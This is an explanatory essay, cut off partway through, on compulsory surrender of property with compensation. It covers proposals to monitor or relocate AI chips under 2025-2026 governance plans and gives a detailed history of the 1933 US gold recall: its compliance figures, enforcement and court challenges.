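# Compulsory surrender of private property with compensation: the 1933 gold recall, gun buybacks and the case of AI chips

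## What is a compulsory surrender with compensation, and why consider one for AI chips?

A compulsory surrender with compensation is a legal command to hand lawfully owned property to the state in return for payment. The United States issued one in 1933, during a banking crisis, for gold coin, gold bullion and gold certificates (paper money redeemable in gold). Australia, Britain, New Zealand and Canada have since banned classes of firearms and offered to pay owners for them. A newer use of the idea would be for AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run AI systems. Several groups that want to slow or halt the most powerful AI systems have published plans for controlling these chips, and private companies already own many of them.

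President Franklin D. Roosevelt's *Executive Order 6102* (1933) gave holders of gold until 1 May to deliver it to a bank in the Federal Reserve System. Each person could keep up to $100, so the amount a household had to deliver depended on who owned the gold. If a husband owned all of a household's $300 in gold coin, he had to deliver $200, and the bank gave him $200 in other currency. If he and his wife each owned half, they had to deliver $100 between them. If they had split the coins equally with a grown daughter, the family could keep them all. An owner who wilfully kept gold covered by the order risked a fine of up to $10,000 and up to ten years in prison.

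This was a surrender order in the strict sense: a legal command to deliver specified property to the state by a deadline, under penalty.

### Surrender orders, paid bans, requisitions and voluntary buybacks

People often confuse surrender orders with other measures in which owners hand over goods and receive money. In a compulsory buyback, the state bans possession of an item and pays owners who hand it in. It usually also grants an amnesty, a period in which it does not prosecute people for possessing the newly banned item. Because the offence is possession, an owner can often comply without giving the item to the government, by altering it so that the ban no longer applies, exporting it or getting a licence. Under such a rule, the husband with $300 could have complied by selling his coins to a buyer abroad.

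A requisition is the compulsory acquisition of goods by the state, usually in war, in return for payment. The government takes the property because it wants to use it. It may take a ship because the navy needs more, for example, not because owning one is considered harmful. Officials also tend to know which ship they want and who owns it, so they avoid the search that a general order to the public involves.

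In a voluntary buyback, the state offers a price, and owners who decline it keep their goods and commit no offence. A large turnout shows that the price attracted people, but it is little evidence of how they would behave under threat of prosecution.

The gold order mixed these categories. It required people to deliver their gold, but it also banned "hoarding", which Roosevelt defined as withdrawing and withholding gold from the recognised and customary channels of trade, and it allowed licences and exempted industrial users. The differences still matter, partly because they affect whether the state has to pay. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires payment for a taking, a government act treated as acquiring private property, but the government can often ban a harmful use without paying.

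### The compliance rate

The usual measure of success is the compliance rate, which is the number of items that owners hand in, or lawfully alter, export or license, divided by the number the order covered when it took effect. The first number is reliable because officials took delivery of each item and paid for it. The second, called the covered stock, is usually an estimate.

Suppose that a government bans a certain device and owners hand in 60,000 of them. (All the figures here are invented.)

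| Estimated covered stock | Compliance rate | Still in private hands |
|---|---|---|
| 75,000 | 80% | 15,000 |
| 150,000 | 40% | 90,000 |
| 300,000 | 20% | 240,000 |

The same 60,000 devices can be presented as a success or a failure, depending on the estimated stock. A low estimate helps a ministry defend its scheme and a high one helps its opponents, so the source of the estimate deserves as much attention as the percentage. The residual stock, in the last column, changes even more than the rate. Between the first row and the last, the rate falls to a quarter of its value while the residual stock grows sixteenfold.

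Better records help only up to a point. Even with a perfect inventory of the $300 household's coins, the Treasury would not have known how many the order covered, because that depended on how the family had divided them.

### Why chips already sold matter

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built or used for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. Training adjusts a model's internal parameters using huge amounts of data, and inference is running the finished model. Chips vary greatly in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, or multiples of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that performs about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). This draft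 treaty comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation which holds that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe.

Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, and they would regulate by total computing capacity instead. Few private individuals come near the proposed limits.

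Regulators are interested in chips because developers of frontier AI, the most capable current models, need thousands of them, and because only a few firms can design or make them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a blogger who supports chip controls, names Nvidia and Huawei among the designers and TSMC, Intel and SMIC among the manufacturers. Inspectors at a handful of factories could therefore track every new chip, but not those that left the factories before inspections began.

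Scher and colleagues argue that existing chips would matter even if new production soon far outnumbered them, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Their draft forbids any training run above 10^24 operations, a little below the computation used to train some leading models of 2025. By their figures, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would reach that limit in under three hours, 1,000 would take about 12 days, and 16 would take two years.

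Because of that arithmetic, a compliance rate that would be excellent for a gun buyback could leave a serious gap for AI chips. If an order brought in 98 per cent of a stock of ten million H100-equivalents (again an invented figure), 200,000 would remain. If one operator could gather those into a single network, they would cross the limit in about an hour and a half.

The compliance rate also depends on what is counted. If ten companies out of a thousand hold nine million of those ten million, and only these ten obey, compliance is 1 per cent by owners and 90 per cent by computing power. Scher and colleagues expect a similar pattern, with most chips in relatively few facilities, so authorities would find most of the computing power quickly and spend much longer on the many small clusters.

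### What the proposals of 2025 and 2026 ask of owners

Scher and colleagues published their draft treaty in November 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) proposed it again the following May. It calls for a coalition led by the United States and China. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each member would have to locate every "covered chip cluster", meaning any linked or co-located set of chips totalling more than 16 H100-equivalents, and move it to a declared facility open to inspectors. Governments would file a register of the chips, update it at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any of them.

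Owners would still own their chips and could keep using them for permitted work, such as running existing models. A data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where it is if inspectors can secure it. Clusters with fewer than 1,000 would have to move to a shared site, and their owners would use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. The appendix adds that governments may buy chips or use subsidised electricity to attract owners to monitored sites. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, and the state could buy them at a lower price.

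The draft is thus a monitoring scheme that includes a surrender of possession. A university laboratory with fifty H100s would still own them but would be legally required to give up physical control. For such an owner, the purchase option works like a small compulsory buyback, because keeping the cluster in the laboratory is illegal and selling it to the state is one of the lawful alternatives.

The plan that drew most attention in 2026 was *AI 2040*, published in July by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It is a year-by-year scenario, offered as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it the United States and China take joint control of new chip supply, locate existing chips, and move them into licensed data centres that each side can audit. According to Astral Codex Ten, whose writer contributed to the scenario, the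 group estimates that governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a rival who hid the rest would need more than a decade to turn them into a decisive advantage. That estimate puts the hour-and-a-half figure above in context, because breaking a training limit is still far from building a superintelligence.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* lists the duties owners would have. Buyers and data centres would register and accept inspection, owners would need permission to resell chips, and the chips would eventually carry software that lets either government halt them. Companies would still train and sell AI on this hardware, under a ceiling that rises over time. This plan, too, would require monitoring and relocation.

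Lighter proposals leave the hardware in place. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, revised in 2025, proposes that custodians of AI hardware report their computation to a national agency and an international one, with legal limits on the amount. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, concerns the location of chips. Its supporters at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund say that the software would confirm only a chip's approximate region, to counter smuggling, and would reveal nothing about the chip's work. Scher and colleagues observe that some other plans do not try to find existing chips, and that others implicitly depend on finding them, since nobody can retrofit a chip without knowing where it is.

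None of these plans would require owners in general to surrender working chips. They treat forced retirement, which means making privately owned chips permanently unavailable through surrender, destruction or disabling, as the harsher option. Scher and colleagues considered it but chose a more permissive agreement to make the plan politically viable and preserve safe uses of existing models. *Article V*, a companion text on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes centralised monitoring as the only currently workable option short of physically destroying the stockpiles. Kokotajlo, replying to readers of *AI 2040*, called Plan S, a longer halt, a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

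### Could governments watch or cap the chips instead?

The case against taking chips is good, and the people who wrote these plans largely accept it. A chip does harm only through the computation it performs. If inspectors can see that computation, or a legal cap can limit it, the state can achieve its aim without having to value and buy an industry's equipment, and hospitals and software firms can keep using their chips. Astral Codex Ten compares chip rules to American rules on addictive medicines, which require factories and pharmacies to register and submit to inspection but haven't turned the country into a police state. It guesses that the chip rules would add a few per cent to the price of chips.

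Remote checks depend on software that an owner can decline to install, and Scher and colleagues judge that the security of current chips would probably not withstand a determined government. They adopt an earlier estimate that on-chip controls able to resist covert tampering by a capable state would take two to five years, and think that retrofitting old chips might take one to two years if authorities were already tracking them. Until such controls exist, monitoring requires inspectors on site. In an emergency, a government might be able to seal or remove chips sooner than it could verify their use.

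A second difficulty with a cap is that a government could change its mind. The chips stay installed and powered, so a state that left the agreement could start a forbidden training run the same day. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this worry, and say that a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild if countries decommissioned both the existing chips and the supply chain behind them. They rely instead on verification and the will to enforce it. The choice between monitoring chips and retiring them depends mainly on whether that reliance is sound, which is a judgement about politics more than hardware. Semafor's reporter thought that the cooperation imagined in *AI 2040* read "a bit like a fairy tale".

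Better algorithms make any scheme based on controlling chips less effective. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continued, a monitoring threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would have to drop to about five after one year and below one after three to give the same protection. Their timetable for registering clusters lists "never" for a single H100. They propose restricting AI research instead, because chip rules of either kind would otherwise eventually have to cover ordinary computers.

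Surrender also requires finding the chips, which is the hardest step of monitoring. An owner who can hide a cluster from inspectors can hide it from a collection officer, and has more reason to do so if the officer will keep it. The decade of delay also assumes that factories stop making chips, because otherwise new chips would replace the ones that owners gave up.

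## What did the 1933 gold recall require, and how much gold came in?

The United States began calling in gold a month before Roosevelt signed Executive Order 6102. Owners and banks returned more gold in that month than in the next ten, so any compliance figure depends heavily on when the count starts.

In early 1933 the law defined the dollar as a fixed weight of gold, and anyone could exchange paper money for gold at $20.67 an ounce. The twelve regional Reserve Banks that made up the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, had to keep gold worth at least 40 per cent of the notes they issued. When large numbers of people asked for gold at once, they drained this reserve.

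### The bank runs and the lists of names

On 14 February 1933 Michigan closed its banks to stop depositors from emptying them, and people in other states began to take out cash. The Federal Reserve Board's *Federal Reserve Bulletin* for April 1933 put the demand for currency between 15 February and 4 March at $1,630 million, including $300 million in gold coin and gold certificates. More than half of that demand came in the first three days of March. The Reserve Banks' reserves exceeded the legal requirement by $1,476 million on 1 February and by $416 million on 4 March, the day Roosevelt took office.

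Roosevelt closed every bank in the country on 6 March and forbade banks to pay out gold. Two days later the Federal Reserve Board telegraphed the Reserve Banks for the names and addresses of everyone who had withdrawn gold since 1 February and did not return it by 13 March. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reprints the telegram in its history of the New Deal and adds that the Reserve Banks also asked their member banks for a separate list of earlier withdrawals. On 9 March Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act, which let the president prohibit gold hoarding. The act also set the prison term and fine that the April order later carried. The Board then extended the deadline for returning gold by two weeks, to 27 March, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (1933) announced the new date to the banks in its district in a letter of 18 March.

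The telegram asked for a list of hoarders and did not mention publishing it, though popular accounts often describe it as a threat to do so. The prospect of prison may have been enough to make people return their gold. A newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's digital newspaper archive, described people carrying gold to the banks in vanity bags, steel chests and trouser pockets, and gave an estimate that $200 million came back in a single week. By 31 March, the Reserve Banks and the Treasury had received $260 million in gold coin and $370 million in gold certificates, according to the Federal Reserve Board.

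Fear was only part of the reason gold came back. Sound banks had begun to reopen on 13 March, and people were redepositing ordinary money too. By a rough comparison of the Board's figures, the Reserve Banks took back about $580 million in currency other than gold between 4 March and 5 April, less than half of the $1,330 million people had withdrawn in the panic. Over the same weeks they took back $645 million in gold coin and certificates, more than twice the gold withdrawn in the panic.

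Part of that difference arose because gold certificates were everyday money. Once banks stopped paying them out, every certificate that a shopkeeper deposited stayed in the banking system. Banks also sent in gold from their own vaults. The coin figures are easier to interpret, since few people shopped with gold coins. About $350 million in gold coin was outside the Treasury and the Reserve Banks in April 1931, before the hoarding of the Depression years began. The amount peaked at $625 million on 4 March 1933 and fell to $365 million by the end of that month. Five days before the order, then, the public and the banks had already returned nearly as much coin as hoarders had withdrawn in two years. Most of the remaining coin was older stock that people had held, lost or forgotten long before the crisis.

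### What the April order required

The Emergency Banking Act already allowed the government to compel the surrender of gold. Federal Reserve History's *Roosevelt's Gold Program* explains that the administration held off, hoping the situation would correct itself, and acted when gold kept flowing out.

Roosevelt's order required individuals, partnerships, associations and corporations in the continental United States to deliver by 1 May all the gold coin, bullion and certificates they owned on or before 28 April, apart from a $100 allowance. Anyone who acquired gold after 28 April had three days to deliver it. The Treasury would repay reasonable costs of transport and insurance. Owners facing extraordinary hardship could ask for more time, but had to apply under oath and state how much gold they had and where it was.

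Several kinds of gold were exempt. Collectors could keep coins with "a recognized special value to collectors of rare and unusual coins". People who used gold in industry, a profession or an art could keep what they needed for customary use within a reasonable time, and miners and refiners could keep normal working stocks. Gold belonging to foreign governments and central banks was also exempt, and the Treasury could license other transactions, such as importing gold to re-export it. The $100 allowance applied only to coins and certificates, so an owner of gold bars had to deliver all of them.

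The Treasury's rules of 29 April, which the Federal Reserve Board printed in its May *Bulletin*, set out how the industrial exemption worked. A dentist who wanted to buy gold, for example, had to file a sworn statement of how much he normally used in 90 days, how much he had used in the previous year and how much he had on hand. Dealers had to keep the names and addresses of their customers and open their records to Treasury inspectors for at least a year. The Treasury thus supervised industrial users more closely than the general public, who filed nothing.

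On 19 April, twelve days before the deadline, Roosevelt made clear at a news conference that he would let the dollar fall against foreign currencies to raise prices at home. The next day he banned the export of gold except under licence. According to *New Deal Changes in the Banking Structure and Monetary Standard* (Friedman and Schwartz, 1980), the price of gold had until then stayed close to $20.67, partly because people expected the suspension of gold payments to be temporary. The price began to rise at once and reached $30 within three months. Anyone who still had gold in the last week of April therefore had reason to expect it would soon be worth more than the bank would pay.

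### From registration to a general ban

By late summer the government was seeking gold that did not appear on the banks' lists. The Manawatu Times' *Secret Hoards of Gold* (1933) reported from Washington on 24 August that the Attorney General, Homer Cummings, had given Roosevelt plans for recovering "hundreds of millions of dollars" of it. On 28 August Roosevelt issued a further order, which required everyone who possessed gold to register it with the Treasury. Owners had to declare what they held, for whom, where and for what purpose, according to the Cato Institute. The deadline was 18 September, and failure to register carried the same maximum penalty as hoarding. In September prosecutors indicted Frederick Barber Campbell, a New York lawyer, for not registering 27 gold bars he had in a bank vault.

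The August order also required a licence to acquire gold, with a few exceptions. *Executive Order 6556* (Roosevelt, 1934) amended the rules on 12 January so that collectors could buy rare coins from one another without a licence. The amendment excluded the $2.50 gold piece unless it was part of a collection with no more than four of the same date, design and mint. Without a limit like this, an owner could have claimed that any number of identical coins was a collection.

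On 28 December 1933 the Secretary of the Treasury removed the $100 allowance and ordered owners to deliver all gold coin, bullion and certificates to the Treasury at the old price, except for rare coins and a few minor items. The Treasury later set a deadline of 17 January 1934. On 15 January, Roosevelt asked Congress for a law giving the government title to all the country's monetary gold. One reason he gave, according to Friedman and Schwartz, was that the government should receive any increase in the dollar value of the gold stock if he reduced the gold content of the dollar.

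Congress passed the Gold Reserve Act on 30 January 1934. It transferred the Reserve Banks' gold to the United States in return for credits in dollars, withdrew gold coins from circulation so that the Mint could melt them into bars, and gave the Treasury control of all gold dealings. The next day Roosevelt fixed the price at $35 an ounce.

Americans could not lawfully own gold bars as an investment for the next four decades, but the rules on coins loosened earlier. Until July 1954, a collector could hold only two coins of each type. The Treasury then removed the limit and declared that every gold coin minted before 5 April 1933 had collector's value. This covered almost every American gold coin in private hands, so people who had kept their coins in 1933 could now own them openly. Congress ended the remaining restrictions on private ownership effective 31 December 1974.

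### What owners gave up on the price

The government paid $20.67 an ounce throughout. Holders of coins and certificates received face value, since a $20 coin contained a little less than an ounce of gold.

Someone who delivered 100 ounces in gold bars on 1 May 1933 would have received $2,067 from the bank. From 31 January 1934 the same bars were officially worth $3,500, so the owner would have given up $1,433, or 41 per cent of the new value. An owner of coins could have kept $100 worth in May but would have had to deliver those too in January.

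That calculation compares the payment with the gold price nine months later. On the day of delivery, the owner received close to the market price, because the dollar had only just begun to fall. The loss came afterwards, when the government lowered the dollar's value against gold. Owners who delivered under the December order received less than the market price even on the day of delivery. According to Friedman and Schwartz, the market price around the January deadline was about $33 an ounce, so 100 ounces were worth about $3,300, but the Treasury still paid $2,067.

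The government paid American miners more for gold than it paid people who surrendered theirs under the recall. From September 1933 the Treasury bought miners' gold at an official price based on the world market, so that the export ban would not cost them money. A press release from the U.S. Treasury (1934) in early January gave a rate of $34.06 an ounce, for newly mined gold only, which was $13.39 more than the recall price.

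The higher price did not apply to gold that owners delivered after the deadline. Three days after the revaluation, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York told banks in *Information from the Secretary of the Treasury Relative to Names and Addresses* (1934) that the amount to be paid for this gold had not changed. The instructions, available on FRASER, the Federal Reserve's online archive, also required banks to record each person's name and address and obtain a signed statement of why the gold had not come in earlier. Late owners therefore received 59 per cent of the metal's value and, in effect, had to admit to an offence.

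The revaluation of gold to $35 an ounce gave the Treasury a paper profit of about $2.8 billion. Most of this came from gold that the government and the Reserve Banks had held before the recall. Between 4 March 1933 and 31 January 1934, the public and the banks surrendered about $920 million in coin and certificates at the old price. The certificates were claims on gold the Treasury already held, so surrendering them cancelled the claims. At the new price, the gold they gave up or had claims on was worth about $640 million more, less than a quarter of the profit.

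### How much gold came in

The table tracks gold coin and gold certificates outside the Treasury and the Reserve Banks, in millions of dollars at the old gold price. The figures come from the Federal Reserve Board and from Friedman and Schwartz, who used the Board's monthly statistics. The 10 May figures and the 31 March certificate figure were calculated by subtraction from the Board's published totals.

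| Date | Gold coin | Gold certificates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January 1933 | 480 | 590 | 1,070 |
| 28 February 1933 | 571 | 649 | 1,220 |
| 4 March 1933 (peak) | 625 | 760 | 1,385 |
| 31 March 1933 | 365 | 395 | 760 |
| 10 May 1933 | 325 | 290 | 615 |
| 31 January 1934 | 287 | 178 | 465 |

When Roosevelt signed the order on 5 April, about $740 million had not yet been turned in. By 10 May, nine days after the deadline, another $125 million had come in, less than a fifth of what came in during the month before the order.

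The compliance rate follows from the choice of starting date, and from whether certificates count.

| Gold counted as covered | Amount at the start ($ million) | Gone by 31 January 1934 ($ million) | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin and certificates, from the 4 March peak | 1,385 | 920 | 66% |
| Coin and certificates, from 28 February | 1,220 | 755 | 62% |
| Coin and certificates, from 5 April | 740 | 275 | 37% |
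| Coin only, from the 4 March peak | 625 | 338 | 54% |
| Coin only, from 31 March | 365 | 78 | 21% |

For the April order alone, 37 per cent is the best of these figures because it starts from the day of the order. There is still a case for 66 per cent, because the Emergency Banking Act and the lists of names were part of the same campaign. A person who returned gold on 10 March for fear of prison was responding to compulsion, even though no surrender order yet existed. But the March total also includes much ordinary money. More than $1 billion in coin and certificates was in circulation at the end of January, before the worst of the panic, and much of it was in tills, wallets and bank vaults. Time magazine exaggerated in 1933 when it reported that $1,500 million in gold money had been "in private hiding" when Roosevelt took office.

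The share of their gold that households surrendered is uncertain for two reasons. The figures include gold in the vaults of commercial banks, which had to deliver it and had little reason or opportunity to hide it, so the public's surrender rate was probably lower than the overall rate. The figures also omit gold bars, although the order covered them.

Exempt gold, by contrast, raises the estimated share that was surrendered. If a million and a half people each kept the full $100, then $150 million of the $740 million was not covered in April, and the share that had come in by 10 May rises from 17 per cent to 21 per cent. The order of 28 December, which removed the allowance, provides a rough test of how much coin people still held under it. If households had held large sums this way and were willing to obey, a surge of coin should have come in. But the stock of coin outside the Treasury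 and the Reserve Banks fell by only 8 per cent, from $311 million at the end of December to $287 million at the end of January. Either the allowance accounted for little of the remaining coin, or most people who had relied on it ignored the new deadline.

### What happened to the missing $287 million in coin

In January 1934 the Federal Reserve dropped the outstanding $287 million in gold coin from its monthly statement of money in circulation. It assumed that people had lost or destroyed most of these coins, exported them without a record or put them in collections, although it accepted that some remained illegally in private hands. It also subtracted this amount from its figures back to 1914.

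Friedman and Schwartz thought this was wrong and tested the innocent explanations one at a time, starting with lost coins. The Director of the Mint had revised the estimate of coin in circulation in 1907 to allow for earlier losses, so they needed to account only for the years since. They had already worked out that people lost about $1 of every $1,000 in circulation each year in national bank notes, which were paper money issued by private banks. An average of $490 million in gold coin was in circulation from 1907 to 1933, so at the same rate, 26 years of losses would come to $12.7 million. People presumably took more care of gold than of paper, which would make the losses smaller.

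Friedman and Schwartz then estimated unrecorded exports, which before 1934 were mainly coins that travellers carried abroad or immigrants sent home. They used late nineteenth-century estimates to find the ratio of missing gold to payments by travellers and immigrants, then applied it to the payments of 1907 to 1933, which gave $80 million. They considered this too high, partly because the later payments included freight charges on imports. Finally, they counted the coin that people turned in after the recall was over, which came to less than $12 million between June 1934 and June 1960.

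Together these come to about $105 million, or 37 per cent of the missing coin. Friedman and Schwartz concluded that people had illegally kept "the bulk of the $287 million", which on their numbers was at least $180 million. They added the coins back to the historical figures for the years before 1934.

The method leaves out melting because its loss rate comes from banknotes, which nobody melts. A jeweller could have turned coins into rings without anyone recording it, but until March 1933 he had no strong reason to, because he could get bars at the legal price. Campbell, for example, got some of his bars in 1932 by handing gold certificates to the Reserve Bank. After the recall began, melting coins was a way to disguise them, so it counts as concealment.

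Miscounting is harder to rule out. Officials could not count the coins in people's homes, so they relied on a running estimate, and any mistake in the 1907 revision would have carried through to 1933. The conclusion allows for some error, but not much. If the estimate was $40 million too high, about 8 per cent of the average circulation, illegally held coin would make up just under half of the $287 million. The estimate would have to be $180 million too high for there to have been no illegally held coin.

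Gold certificates, which were also illegal to own privately, provide a check on Friedman and Schwartz's loss rate. About $178 million in certificates was outstanding at the end of January 1934. By the end of 1960, people had returned 83 per cent of them, leaving $30 million outstanding. Friedman and Schwartz had used their loss rate to predict that $24 million would be lost for good. The two figures are close, so the method seems to work, at least for paper money.

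The public returned about 4 per cent of the missing coin, a smaller share than of the missing certificates. The difference is easy to explain if the coins still existed. A $20 coin contained almost $34 worth of gold at the new price, but a bank would pay only $20 for it. A certificate was worth only its face value, so its owner lost nothing by taking it to a bank. Loss alone does not explain the difference, because there is no reason to think that people lost gold coins much more often than banknotes.

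Henderson (2010), an economist, reads Friedman and Schwartz's calculation as evidence of civil disobedience, and suggests that the Federal Reserve revised its old statistics rather than admit how many people had refused to comply. The calculation supports the claim that people kept the coins, but it doesn't show why. If the $180 million was divided among people holding $100 each, 1.8 million people had some of it, and many of them were acting lawfully until the allowance ended in December 1933. Some who kept their coins after that may not have known they were breaking the law.

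Surviving coins are weak evidence of how well the public complied. Coin World's *Government calls in American gold* (2015) reports that the Mint struck nearly three million $20 pieces in 1931 and that only 100 to 150 are thought to survive. This would indicate high compliance only if the public had held the coins, but few people used gold coins even then, and most of those $20 pieces had probably never left official vaults when the Mint melted them.

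Excluding estimated losses and exports raises the share of gold coin that came in from 21 per cent on the official figures to 29 per cent. Subtracting $93 million from both the stock at the end of March and the amount left at the end of January gives a covered stock of about $272 million, of which $78 million came in. The remaining stock, about $194 million, was still more than twice what the order and its successors had collected in coin.

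### How the government enforced the recall

Enforcement relied on the lists that the banks had compiled in March. According to the National Archives' *Classification 81*, a guide to the FBI's old gold-hoarding files, the director sent each of the 21 field offices the names of possible hoarders that the local Reserve Bank had supplied. Agents then visited the people on the list and reported back.

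*Turned in Gold*, a local newspaper story in Utah Digital Newspapers, reports that about 5,000 people had withdrawn gold and not returned it when the Department of Justice began its campaign. Most then gave it up, but nearly 300 were still refusing when the story appeared. If those figures are right, about 94 per cent of the people the government could name complied once it contacted them. Time's *JUDICIARY* column reported that known hoarders had surrendered $38.9 million by late September. If this came from the same roughly 4,700 people who complied, they had held about $8,000 each on average.

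The named hoarders surrendered only about 3 per cent of the gold that had been out at the March peak. In the same Time column, Attorney General Cummings put the gold that holdouts still had at $560 million, broadly in line with the Federal Reserve's figures for the period. The column's figure of more than $300 million surrendered by unknown hoarders since the April order is harder to reconcile with a total fall of only $180 million, from $740 million to $560 million.

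Time also wrote that some 30,000 people had defied the orders. If they had held the whole $560 million, the average would have been nearly $19,000 each, or about 900 ounces. Some were certainly rich, but it is much more likely that a large part of the $560 million was in small lawful holdings, in bank vaults, abroad, or lost. The government had good information on people who had gone to a bank during the panic, but very little on those who had owned gold for years.

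Few people were prosecuted. Campbell was the first person indicted, almost five months after the May deadline, and Time presented his case as the test that would determine action against the other holdouts. A reliable total of prosecutions is hard to find, but later accounts name only a handful, several of them against dealers who traded gold without a licence. In 1935 the Department of Justice told the FBI to stop investigating gold hoarding and to pass further correspondence to the Secret Service, then part of the Treasury. If there were 30,000 holdouts, even a hundred prosecutions would have reached only one in 300.

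### The silver order of 1934

Roosevelt also ordered owners to surrender silver. Executive Order 6814, of 9 August 1934, gave them 90 days to deliver their bullion to the Mint for about 50 cents an ounce. It exempted silver coins and small industrial stocks, so it affected few households and mainly applied to dealers and investors who held bars. The government had far fewer owners to find than it had with gold, and most of them were in business and kept accounts.

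The pricing followed the gold precedent. Friedman and Schwartz record that in December 1933 Roosevelt had told the Mint to buy newly mined American silver at 64.6 cents an ounce, when the market price was about 44 cents. Owners of existing bars received roughly 14 cents an ounce less than the miners. However, their payment was close to the market price at the time, and the government did not follow the silver order with a large official revaluation, as it had with gold.

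## Did the courts make the government pay what the gold was worth?

None of the courts that heard the main challenges to the gold recall made the government pay more than the old gold price. The first challenger won part of his case, but only because the wrong official had issued the order.

### Campbell and the power to requisition gold

Frederick Barber Campbell, the New York lawyer whom prosecutors indicted first, kept his 27 gold bars at the Chase National Bank. The bank charged a fee for storing them and had agreed in writing to return them on demand. In mid-September 1933 it told him it would have to report the bars to the Treasury and surrender any he had no licence for. Campbell asked for them back, the bank refused, and he sued. He argued his own case and, according to United Press Association's *Charge of Hoarding*, was ready to go to gaol to defend his constitutional rights.

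A grand jury charged him on two counts, for failing to file the sworn return that Roosevelt's order of 28 August required and for continuing to own the bars without a licence more than 30 days after that order. The indictment put the bars' value at $200,000 or more, while Time put it at $135,000 at the old gold price. If both figures are right, the prosecutors used something close to the world price, which the government was not offering to owners.

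*Campbell v. Chase Nat. Bank of City of New York* (Woolsey, 1933) upheld the recall in principle. Campbell had argued that a gold bar, unlike a coin, is an ordinary commodity outside Congress's power over money. Judge Woolsey replied that the deciding factor was bullion's effect on the currency. Because gold was "a potential source of currency and credit", he held, Congress could control it when a national emergency required.

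Woolsey then compared two sections of the Emergency Banking Act. One allowed the President to investigate, regulate or prohibit hoarding, and Roosevelt had issued his orders under it. The other allowed the Secretary of the Treasury to requisition gold and required him to pay an equivalent amount in other currency. Woolsey reasoned that an order to give up ownership is a requisition, and that Congress had given that power only to the Secretary, who had not yet used it.

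The distinction affected whether owners could insist on payment. When the federal government takes property, courts treat it as having promised to pay, but only if Congress had authorized the official to take it. An owner who obeyed the August order would have given up gold to someone with no power to take it and could not have sued for the money, while one who disobeyed risked prison. Woolsey called this confiscatory. He relied on a Supreme Court case from Alaska, where a general had occupied a company's mining claim to build an army post. The government owed nothing for the five months before the Secretary of War approved the occupation.

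Woolsey therefore dismissed the second count. He let the first stand, because the act plainly allowed the President to demand information, and the Secretary would learn from the returns whom to send requisition notices to. Campbell objected that filing a return would have forced him to admit breaking the April order. Woolsey answered that Campbell should have raised this on the form instead of refusing to file it.

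In the same passage Woolsey remarked that the April order was also invalid, again because the wrong official had issued it. The remark decided nothing in the case. If he was right, everyone who had delivered gold by 1 May 1933 had obeyed an order without legal force, though the banks had paid them on delivery.

The government closed the gap within three months. On 28 December the Secretary himself issued the order that ended the $100 allowance, under the section that allowed him to requisition gold. The Gold Reserve Act of January 1934 then ratified all the earlier orders made under the banking act. Woolsey had dismissed Campbell's civil suits on procedural grounds, and Campbell lost again in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *Campbell v. Chase Nat. Bank*.

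### The gold clauses

The cases that reached the Supreme Court were mainly about promises to pay in gold. Lenders had long protected themselves against devaluation with a gold clause, a term in a bond or loan that required the borrower to repay in gold coin of the weight and purity in force when the contract was made. Roosevelt's devaluation cut the dollar from 25.8 grains of standard gold to just over 15.2, so a borrower with a $1,000 gold-clause debt would have owed about $1,693 in the new dollars.

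Congress had cancelled these clauses in its Joint Resolution of 5 June 1933, which declared them contrary to public policy and allowed borrowers to repay every debt dollar for dollar in any legal currency. Creditors sued, and on 18 February 1935 the Supreme Court ruled against them in the three main cases, each by five votes to four. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote all three majority opinions, and the same four justices dissented each time.

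The government said it had owed about $21 billion in gold-clause debt in May 1933 and still owed about $12 billion when the justices heard the cases. Paying the remaining bondholders at the new rate would have cost about $8 billion extra, more than twelve times the cost of paying the new price to everyone who had surrendered coin and certificates in the recall.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Norman v. Baltimore & Ohio Railroad Co* (1935) concerned half a year's interest on a $1,000 railroad bond. The coupon was for $22.50 and fell due on 1 February 1934, the day after the devaluation. Its owner, Norman, demanded $38.10.

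The majority read the gold clause as a promise to pay money, measured in gold, not to deliver gold itself. It reasoned that people make contracts subject to the powers of Congress, so a lawful use of those powers is not a taking even if it defeats a contract. The justices asked only whether Congress had acted arbitrarily, and decided it had not. Enforcing the clauses would have given creditors a reason to hoard gold, and railroads and cities, which earned their income in devalued dollars, would have owed $1.69 for every dollar of debt.

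### Nortz: a surrender with no loss

F. Eugene Nortz's case was the closest to the recall, because he had obeyed the surrender order and then sued over the price. The U.S. Supreme Court took the facts in *Nortz v. United States* (1935) from his petition. He owned gold certificates with a face value of $106,300. On 17 January 1934, the Treasury's deadline, he presented them and asked for gold coin. The Treasury refused, so he handed them over under protest and received $106,300 in notes that he could not exchange for gold.

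Nortz claimed that the certificates had entitled him to 5,104.22 ounces of gold, slightly less than the 5,143 ounces that $106,300 bought at the old price. He valued gold at $33.43 an ounce or more, which made his entitlement worth $170,634.07, and sued for the difference between that and what the Treasury had paid him.

| | Nortz's calculation | The majority's calculation |
|---|---|---|
| What he could have got for the gold coin | $170,634.07 | $106,300.00 |
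| What the Treasury paid him | $106,300.00 | $106,300.00 |
| Loss | $64,334.07 | $0 |

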